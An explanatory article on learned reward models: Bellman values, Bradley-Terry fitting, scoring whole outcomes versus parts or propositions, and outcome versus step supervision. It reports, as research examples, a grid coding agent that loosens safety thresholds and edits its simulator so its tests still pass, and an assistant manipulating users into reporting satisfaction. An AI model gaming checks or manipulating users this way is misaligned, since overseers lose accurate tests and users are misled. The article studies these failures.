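# What learned reward models score: whole outcomes, parts, or propositions about who is pleased by what

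## What a reward model takes in and what it gives back

A reward model is a learned function that gives a number to something an AI system has done or written. Developers usually fit it to human judgments and then train the system to score higher. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

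### Reward, value and predicted reward

The reward function is the rule that gives the training signal. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard account in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018). At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action; one step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. One complete run is an episode, and its full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The reward is always a single number, but states and actions can be as elaborate as the designer likes. In the chapter's example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria, a state lists sensor readings and ingredients, and an action sets a temperature and a stirring rate.

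A value function covers more than one step. It estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, given a policy, which is the agent's way of choosing actions. Designers often count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The total from time t onward is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

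The last expression reduces the whole future to one reward plus a discounted remainder. Averaging it over everything that might happen gives the Bellman equation for the value of a state s under a policy π:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\bigr)$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′ and reward r. The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

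Suppose a robot fetches an empty can in three steps, with γ = 0.9. Climbing the ramp from its dock drains the battery and earns −2. Passing through a gate earns −1. The robot then grabs at the can, which earns 10 if the grab succeeds, with probability 0.8, and 0 if it fails. The easiest way to find the values is to start from the end:

- at the can: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- at the gate: −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2
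- at the dock: −2 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 3.58

Averaging the returns of whole episodes gives the same answer. A successful run returns −2 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 5.2 and a failed one returns −2.9, and weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 3.58. So the first step has a negative reward even though the dock, where the step begins, has a positive value. Value also changes with the robot's behavior. If the robot switches to a careless grab that succeeds half the time, the value of standing at the can drops from 8 to 5, but the reward function stays the same.

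Sutton and Barto want designers to keep reward and value separate. For example, a chess program should get reward for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Taking a queen usually helps the program win later, and the value function should reflect that.

All this assumes that someone can write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg: people recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to write a rule for one in terms of the robot's sensors. A reward model instead learns to predict the reward from examples of human judgment. It takes over the environment's role of returning rewards, as Nathan Lambert puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The agent may still learn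 a value function, which then estimates future *predicted* reward. Lambert also warns that RLHF papers use "value" both for an estimate of future reward, as in "value function", and for a moral principle, often without marking the difference.

### From pairwise choices to one score

People are bad at giving absolute scores. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and still pick the better of two answers with confidence. Reward modelling therefore mostly starts from choices between pairs. The standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two items have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers item 1 is

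$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

In their experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds per choice on average. The reward model took in one observation and one action at a time and returned a number. The sum of those numbers over a clip went into the formula as the clip's score. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Work on control tasks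 still uses the summed form. For example, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines its reward model this way.

With language models the scored unit grew. Write x for the prompt and y for the response. In the common design, which *RRC* (2026) describes, a language model reads x and y together, and a single linear layer turns its final internal representation into one number, r(x, y), for the entire response. Training takes each pair in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, and lowers the loss

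$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is larger. After many thousands of corrections, the model can score a response that no one has compared with another.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit both facts. They also imply that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time, even though nobody compared that pair. If people actually preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no three scores could match all the data, and the fit would be a compromise. Because the formula gives each answer a single score, it can't represent an answer being better than B in one respect and worse than C in another.

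A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that the absolute score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. A poem that scores 7 and tax advice that scores 5 are responses to different prompts, and nothing in the training data ranks one above the other.

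Some newer reward models return more than a number. *RightDiff* (2026) contrasts scalar models, which give no explicit account of why one response is better, with generative ones, which write out a judgment before giving a preference. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, counts both as reward models and notes that written critiques may need further processing before a training algorithm can use them. The written reasons make it easier to see what a judgment is based on, though they don't establish whether that basis is the right one.

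### What the score is a score of

A reward model computes a score from its input, which is called its argument. The model of Christiano and colleagues literally took in an observation and an action (for Atari, the last four observations), and a chatbot's reward model takes in two pieces of text. But the score depends on more than anyone meant to measure. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a single score compresses, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used to make the choice.

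The useful question is what the score should depend on. One can put it exactly. Let g be a rule that takes a prompt and response and returns the thing that matters about them, and let u be a function that scores things of that kind. Then the reward model scores those things, and nothing else, if

$$r(x, y) = u\bigl(g(x, y)\bigr)$$

for every x and y. If g returns the outcome that a response would bring about, two responses with the same outcome must get the same score, however different their wording. A different g gives a different demand. Designers disagree about what g should return, and there are four main candidates.

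A *whole outcome* is everything that results from a course of action, taken as one object. A *part of an output* is a piece of what the system produced, such as a sentence or a step in a plan. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a proposition's desirability is the number an agent attaches to its being true. An *attitude* is a person's stance toward something, such as being pleased or displeased that it is so.

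An example shows the difference between whole outcomes, parts, and propositions about who is pleased by what. Suppose a town keeps its weekly street market. Ann is pleased that it stays, but Ben, who lives beside it, is displeased. Cara dislikes Ben and is pleased that he is displeased. The council acted on an AI system's advice, a three-step plan to renew the licence, sweep the square after closing, and open at eight.

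| Object scored | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole outcome | Everything that follows from keeping the market, with Ann, Ben and Cara all in it, under one number | Which feature of the outcome earned the number |
| Part of an output | A separate number for each step, such as "renew the licence" | How the steps work together, and any reaction that belongs to no single step |
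| Proposition | One number for "the market stays", another for "Ben is displeased that the market stays" | Whatever the proposition leaves open; "the market stays" does not settle how Cara feels |
| Attitude | Ann is pleased that the market stays; Ben is displeased that it stays; Cara is pleased that Ben is displeased | Effects that nobody has an attitude toward, and how much each person's attitude should count |

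A statement about someone's attitude, such as "Cara is pleased that Ben is displeased", is true or false, so it is also a proposition, and anyone who scores propositions can score it. The disagreement is over whether propositions that aren't about attitudes, such as "the square is clean on Sunday morning", can be scored directly. Someone who scores only attitudes first has to find a person who is pleased that the square is clean.

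The example includes Cara because current practice has no obvious way to represent her kind of preference. According to Lambert's book, a minority of economists hold that people have preferences about each other's preferences, and RLHF does not reflect this view. If Cara were a judge, she would choose the response that keeps the market, as Ann would. The data would contain identical records of their two choices, pooled with Ben's opposite one.

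One proposal about the brain makes propositions look closer to something a machine could learn to score. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes a learned function that takes in a thought and scores it. If the concept "the moon" has come to have good associations, the function raises the score of a thought when that concept is active in it. The function's input is a piece of the thinker's own representation, not the real moon or a whole state of the world.

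### Finer parts and finer distinctions

People who find a single score too crude often ask for a finer one, and the word has two meanings here.

One option is to score smaller pieces of the output. Wu uses "reward granularity" for the distinction between models that score an output as a whole and process reward models, which score its intermediate steps. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) list more things a criterion may apply to: tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), reasoning steps, whole responses, or checklist items. Checklist items fit this list awkwardly, because an item such as "The advice is polite" may be true of the whole response without referring to any particular part of the text.

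The checklist item already points to the other meaning, which is to distinguish several facts or attitudes within one outcome. Ben's displeasure and Cara's pleasure at it are two facts about one town on one market day. Dividing the day into hours or the square into stalls won't separate them, because Cara's attitude is about Ben's. Dividing the outcome by person doesn't work either. If we score each person's mood separately, with +1 for pleased and −1 for displeased, the total for Ann, Ben and Cara is 1. The scores and the total would be the same if Cara had nothing against Ben and simply liked cheap vegetables, because a list of moods leaves out what each person is pleased or displeased about.

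A reward model can therefore score small parts of a plan without scoring anyone's attitudes. A process reward model that marks every step of the council's plan as correct or incorrect does this. A function on whole outcomes returns only one number per outcome, but it can still distinguish attitudes. It can give different numbers to the town where Cara enjoys Ben's annoyance and the town where she enjoys the vegetables, because these are different outcomes.

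## The case for scoring whole outcomes

On this view, the rule g in the formula above should return everything that a response brings about, and the reward model should give that whole a single number. The argument starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's claim in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Parts can also combine badly. Pleasure is usually good, but Moore counted cruelty, which includes enjoying another person's pain, among the great evils. Cara's pleasure at Ben's annoyance may therefore make the town worse.

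Additive scoring gets such cases wrong. Suppose the council could open the market at six instead of eight, and could hire a brass band to play at opening time. Opening at six without a band is worth 2 to the town, because traders catch the early commuters, and a band at eight is worth 3, but doing both is worth −8. A scorer that adds fixed numbers gives the combination 5 and ranks it first, so an AI system that searches for the highest score will recommend it.

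Fixed scores work only if each part makes the same difference whatever accompanies it. If v is the value of a set of measures, then for any two measures a and b we need

$$v(\{a, b\}) - v(\{a\}) = v(\{b\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

In this example, the band adds 3 to the score of a market that opens at eight and subtracts 10 from the score of one that opens at six. A score for the whole outcome doesn't require each part to contribute the same amount regardless of the other parts. It can equal the sum of the parts where adding is right and differ from it elsewhere, so it can express everything an additive score can.

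### A utility for every outcome

Moore's argument does not establish that a sensible score for wholes exists. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one does, provided that a person's preferences among gambles meet four axioms. A gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use the axioms in this form:

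- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a p chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as a p chance of B, with C otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

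Preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom suggests a way to measure u. Suppose we give utility 1 to the market staying as it is and 0 to its closing. If Ann is indifferent between moving the market to Tuesday and a gamble with a 70% chance that it stays and a 30% chance that it closes, then the move has utility 0.7 for her. We could use any other two numbers, with the higher one for staying, and the move's utility would still be 70% of the way from the lower number to the higher.

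The proof uses no facts about what an outcome contains. The outcome with the brass band at six gets its own utility, so nobody has to work out what the band contributes.

The argument is that a score for wholes exists, but current training doesn't necessarily find it. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores depends on how reliably judges pick one answer over the other, while the gap between two utilities depends on what risks a person would accept to get one instead of the other. Nearly every judge would prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the Bradley–Terry gap is large, but the utility gap is small because nobody would risk much to have the typo removed.

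### When a whole breaks up into rewards

Reinforcement learning normally collects reward step by step, so anyone who scores whole outcomes needs to know when step-by-step rewards are enough. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, they always are, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions that preferences must meet for this hypothesis to hold.

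Their outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. The four axioms above give each history h a utility u(h). One can then define the reward for a new step t as the change it makes:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each depends on everything that came before it, so this method still scores whole histories. The usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step.

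To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories A and B. Under the axiom, this multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

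$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

This is the previous section's formula for the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they meet all five axioms.

Under the fifth rule, an early step may shrink the differences between later ones but may not reverse them. The brass band example violates this rule. If we don't decide to open at six, hiring the band is better than not hiring it by 3. If we do, hiring it is worse by 10, and multiplying 3 by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot give −10. People's goals often break this rule, since what we should do next often depends on what we have already done.

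### Tasks that step-by-step reward cannot express

Suppose a program gives out the best pitch in the market on Saturday and again on Sunday. A baker and a florist both want it, and each should get it once. The program's state is only the day of the week. Write S_b and S_f for the reward for giving the pitch to the baker or the florist on Saturday, and U_b and U_f for the same on Sunday. We want both fair weekends to score higher than both unfair ones:

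- fair: S_b + U_f and S_f + U_b
- unfair: S_b + U_b and S_f + U_f

The two fair totals add up to S_b + S_f + U_b + U_f, and so do the two unfair totals. The fair totals therefore can't both be larger than the unfair ones, whatever rewards we choose. Discounting Sunday doesn't help, because it shrinks U_b and U_f by the same factor.

This is a version of a two-state task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In that task, an agent must take a different action in each state. In another of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets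 had no such reward.

A score for the whole weekend can simply be 1 if each trader had the pitch once and 0 otherwise. The designer could instead add who got the pitch on Saturday to the state, so that Sunday's reward can depend on it. This works too, but the designer has to know in advance which facts about the past will matter.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. One of their results concerns caution. A cautious person might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble has a higher expected total of 5.5. Scoring each whole run by the square root of its total ranks the safe policy higher, with a score of about 2.24 against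 an average of about 1.66 for the gamble.

Skalse and Abate prove that changing the step reward can't have the same effect in general, for discount rates of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, which leaves attitudes to risk unchanged. A suitable reward may exist for a particular environment, because many trajectories are impossible there, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment.

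Even scores for whole trajectories can't capture some tasks. Skalse and Abate consider ranking policies by the lowest of several expected totals, which might serve as a rule of fairness. For example, if the pitch on a single day is worth 1 to whichever trader gets it, giving it outright to either trader leaves the other with 0. A fair coin toss gives each an expected 0.5, so the rule prefers the toss. But the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its two results and can't exceed both, so the rule conflicts with the independence axiom.

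A defender of whole outcomes can reply that the outcome includes how the baker got the pitch. Winning it in a fair toss is then a different outcome from receiving it as a favor, and may have a higher utility. This reply saves the theory but weakens it, because the more detail counts as part of an outcome, the fewer preferences the axioms exclude and the less a designer can infer about one outcome from choices among others.

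The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" requires an even broader notion of outcome. A robot can keep that ability without ever using it, so the record of its states and actions doesn't show whether it obeyed. Skalse and Abate show that for any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies as this instruction requires. But no single reward does so in every environment. A score for trajectories has the same problem unless the scorer also receives information about what the robot could have done. The whole-outcome view is therefore strongest when "everything that results" includes the options left open as well as what happened.

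### Learning from one label per run

One label for a whole trajectory seems to give a learner much less information than a label for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the loss is modest. Their learner receives n recorded trajectories of H steps, each with only its total reward. It searches a set of candidate step rewards for the one whose sums best match the totals. Write J(π) for the true expected total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the total that the fitted reward predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

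$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \, \log(|\mathcal{R}| / \delta)}{n}}$$

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidates, and C_sa measures how well the data cover what the new policy π does. For every state and action, we divide how often π takes that action in that state by how often the recorded policy did. C_sa is the largest of these ratios.

The advance is the use of C_sa, where earlier analyses tended to compare the probabilities of entire trajectories, which can differ enormously. Suppose the recorded policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, the new policy always picks the first, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. The new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded policy did, so C_sa is 2. But it follows its one trajectory about a million (2²⁰) times as often.

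Fitting a reward to whole outcomes can miss errors that cancel within a run, such as overrating the first half of every run and underrating the second half by the same amount. But if many runs pass through the same state, the data join many different first halves to many different second halves there. Only errors that cancel in nearly all those combinations survive the fitting, and they largely cancel for the new policy too.

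The guarantee assumes that the trajectories come independently from one fixed policy, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the label equals the sum of the step rewards. The bound is useful only if C_sa is small, which is a problem for chatbots. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that C_sa then essentially reduces to the comparison of whole trajectories. Learning from pairwise choices instead of totals introduces a further factor of e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total, which is about 22,000 for V = 5.

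Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that using only totals makes the policy's shortfall, in the worst case, larger by a factor of H, the number of steps, than using a label for each step. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so matching the step-labelled result takes about H² times as many, or 400 times as many for a 20-step task, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both papers concern recorded data. For agents that must explore as they learn, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a fundamental separation between the two kinds of feedback.

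The assumption about sums causes the most trouble for the whole-outcome view. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues holds when the value of a whole is the sum of its parts, but Moore's argument matters when it isn't. In that case, even the right score for a whole may be too hard to learn from examples. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories when a run of H steps succeeds only if every step is right, like opening a combination lock. With two options at each of 20 steps, random attempts succeed about once in a million runs, so nearly every label the learner sees is 0. Labels on the steps would reveal the combination quickly. Some nonlinear scores are easier, and Ren and Xie identify a class of them that a learner can handle with a manageable amount of data.

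Designers can sometimes use outcomes to score individual steps. If they can restart an agent from any point and see how the run ends, they can estimate the advantage of an action, which is the expected total reward after taking it minus the value of the state, both under some reference policy. Jia and colleagues prove that training on exact advantages gives the same best policy as training on the original reward.

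Scoring each step by its Q-value, the expected total reward from that action onward, can rank a worse route above a better one. Suppose one three-step route earns a reward of 0.6 at the first step, and another earns 0.4 at the last. The first route is better, but adding up the Q-values counts the late reward at every step, so the first route scores 0.6 and the second scores 1.2. Advantages, which measure how much each action changes the expected total, avoid this repeated counting, and the resulting step scores are still derived from the outcome.

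Outcome rewards have also worked in practice. *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey by Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), reports that they were enough to train DeepSeek's R1 model to reason. It also warns that on the open web they may reward spurious correlations and so amplify hallucinations.

### The objection from capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective consequentialist if its reward depends only on the outcome. An agent with such an objective may reach the outcome by any means, and they argue that this freedom becomes catastrophic once agents are capable enough. The alternative is to evaluate actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do.

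One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

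The formal model has a designer, whose true reward r\* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1, and an agent that never sees r\*. The agent gets a proxy r̂, which could be a reward model fitted to human choices. It then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on two baselines:

- V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by a randomly initialized network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
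- V̄ is the best expected true reward from skilfully maximizing a reward function that carries no such information. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. The model treats V̄ as close to 0 and well below V₀.

A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold V† between these baselines. The main theorem concerns how much the proxy must reveal about r\* if the agent is to stay above the threshold. In bits,

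$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\bigl(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma / 2\bigr), \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1 - a) \log_2 \frac{1 - a}{1 - b}$$

The term σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the arbitrary-purpose case. For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The term p_att is the highest of these probabilities.

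Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then D is only about 4 bits. But if even the easiest outcome to arrange has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, assuming that nobody used the designer's preferences to select the pairs, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion comparisons. The number is so large because any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, and the agent therefore needs a long list of alternatives.

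The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. The second is that r\* is independent of which outcomes are attainable, so the full range of what an agent could bring about gives no clue to what the designer wants. Today's ordinary behavior can still lead to good outcomes under this second assumption. But the assumption is doubtful in a town or a power grid, which people built to suit themselves.

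Marklund and colleagues address the first assumption with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells so that the true reward is constant within a cell and independent between cells. p_att then becomes the chance of reaching the easiest *cell*. They argue that this barely helps. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, the bound doesn't change.

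The bound is much lower for a broad cell, such as all the outcomes in which the grid supplies power for a year and nobody tampers with the sensors. An agent would almost never manage to produce one exact record of the year's sensor readings, but it might well be able to produce some record in this cell. If it can do so half the time, and D is still 4 bits, the bound falls from 4 billion bits to 8. Safety surely requires more than 8 bits, but the comparison shows how much the bound depends on the size of the cells. The main question is whether people's preferences follow broad patterns that extend to unfamiliar outcomes, or contain so many exceptions that a capable agent will find one that the designer never mentioned.

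The result also requires the designer to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent to pursue the proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing both requirements. An agent that keeps asking about outcomes it is unsure of doesn't need a complete specification at the start. Developers can also limit how hard the agent optimizes, for instance by penalizing policies that stray far from a base model. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint does better than V₀. But restraint also limits how much good the agent can do.

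Scoring the parts of an outcome and adding the scores does not by itself avoid the theorem, because the sum is still a function of the whole outcome. Similarity between outcomes lowers the bound, because a judgment about one then carries over to many others. A defender of scoring whole outcomes can therefore still claim that the score should depend on the whole, while conceding that designers have to teach it through features that many outcomes share.

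## The case for scoring parts of an output

A score for a whole answer doesn't tell a training algorithm which part of the answer earned it. Suppose an AI system writes the council a ten-sentence report with one false sentence, and a judge rejects it. A single low score makes all ten sentences less likely in future. A score for each sentence can discourage the false one and leave the others alone. This training also helps with other reports, because the same kind of mistake turns up in many of them.

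The additive scorer misjudged the brass band because it gave each measure a fixed score. Scoring parts doesn't require assuming that each part has a fixed value. A process reward model, which scores an answer step by step, usually reads the earlier steps too, so it can give "hire a band" a high score after "open at eight" and a low one after "open at six". The argument for scoring parts is that people judge parts more reliably than wholes, and that training makes better use of those judgments.

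### Where the labels come from

Most of the research concerns reasoning steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a model's solution to a math problem next to a reference solution. The annotators marked the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones were labeled incorrect. Each label therefore describes the solution up to that point, not just the latest step.

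*VersaPRM* (2025) defines a good step differently, as one that is accurate, easy to verify, consistent with what came before, and reasonable to try. A good step may correct an earlier mistake, and it can still be good if it leads nowhere. A step that is true but redundant is rated only "OK".

Because human labels are expensive, later researchers automated the labeling. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes using Monte Carlo rollouts for this. A program takes a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it many times, and counts how many endings reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the step gets 0.75. This number estimates the chance of success from that point on, which is a value in the reinforcement learning sense.

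These definitions can give the same step different labels. Suppose a solution gives the number of market stalls as 30, and the next step corrects it to 40. The correction counts as incorrect under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, because a mistake came before it. It counts as good by the standard in *VersaPRM*. It would probably also score highly if labeled by rollouts, because most endings now reach the right answer. Before comparing two process reward models, it helps to check whether they learned from the same kind of label.

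Text without clear steps has to be divided another way. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark the stretches of an answer that contained errors. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore scored irrelevance, repetition and incoherence for each part of a sentence, factual errors for each sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. Scoring each sentence for factual accuracy comes close to scoring single claims, although one sentence may make several.

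A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points, and it can cover things that step and sentence scores miss. People can write one, or a language model can write it from the task description.

### Combining the scores

To choose between answers, a designer has to turn the part scores s₁, …, sₙ into one number. Three common rules are

$$S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad S_{\min} = \min_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_i s_i$$

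where wᵢ is the weight of part i. Suppose the council asks how much it will earn from stall fees next year, and an AI system writes three answers. A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. With equal weights of 1, each rule picks a different winner:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | **4.30** | 0.50 | 0.407 |
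| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 3.20 | **0.80** | 0.410 |
| C | 0.95, 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.70 | **0.665** |

The sum favors long answers. If A included the remark "fees are payable in pounds", with a score of 0.99, its sum would rise to 5.29 even though its calculation would be no better. Averaging removes this bonus but still favors A, because four strong steps make up for a weak one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the step scores to score a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. But the product favors short answers. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36, so a model can raise its score by packing several moves into one step. Using the lowest step score instead removes the direct penalty for length, but a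 solution with five bad steps can then get the same score as a solution with one.

In a calculation, one wrong step usually ruins the answer, so it makes sense to use the product or the minimum of the step scores. Adding the scores is better for a list of independent suggestions for the market, where a bad one does little harm to the rest. To choose a method, a designer who scores parts still needs a view about how they contribute to the whole.

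Wu and colleagues used a weighted sum of scores for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. In their example, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says falsely that boiling takes longer there, and its second says correctly that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for accuracy. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy, and the answer as a whole gets another 0.3 for completeness.

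The total is 0.9, even though the answer is wrong. If a bare "Yes" earned 0.3 and 0.5 but lost 0.3 for missing information, its total would be 0.5, lower than the wrong answer's. The method's advantage is that it applies the penalty at the end of the false sentence, which identifies the sentence to change in training.

### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right final answer, while another imitated solutions written by people. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The last column gives the share of correct answers that contained at least one wrong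 step.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Right answer, faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The kind of feedback made little difference to how often the final answer was right, but it did affect the reasoning. In one example, a model correctly worked out how many face masks a man uses in two days, but wrote along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for faulty steps are noisy. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if only errors that both raters noticed count, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

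Training on final answers also required much less human-written text, one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. The outcome reward model, trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the agreement with step labels may not hold outside math, where a bad step may help an agent get a good rating, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

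They also offer a safety argument for step feedback, which their experiments didn't test. An assistant that earns reward for a user's total satisfaction has a reason to push the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead scores each action on its merits, later changes in the user's preferences don't affect that score. This addresses the worry about capable agents in the previous section. But the person has to understand the actions. Someone can reward a chip layout for its low power consumption without knowing how to design one, but scoring each step of the design takes an expert.

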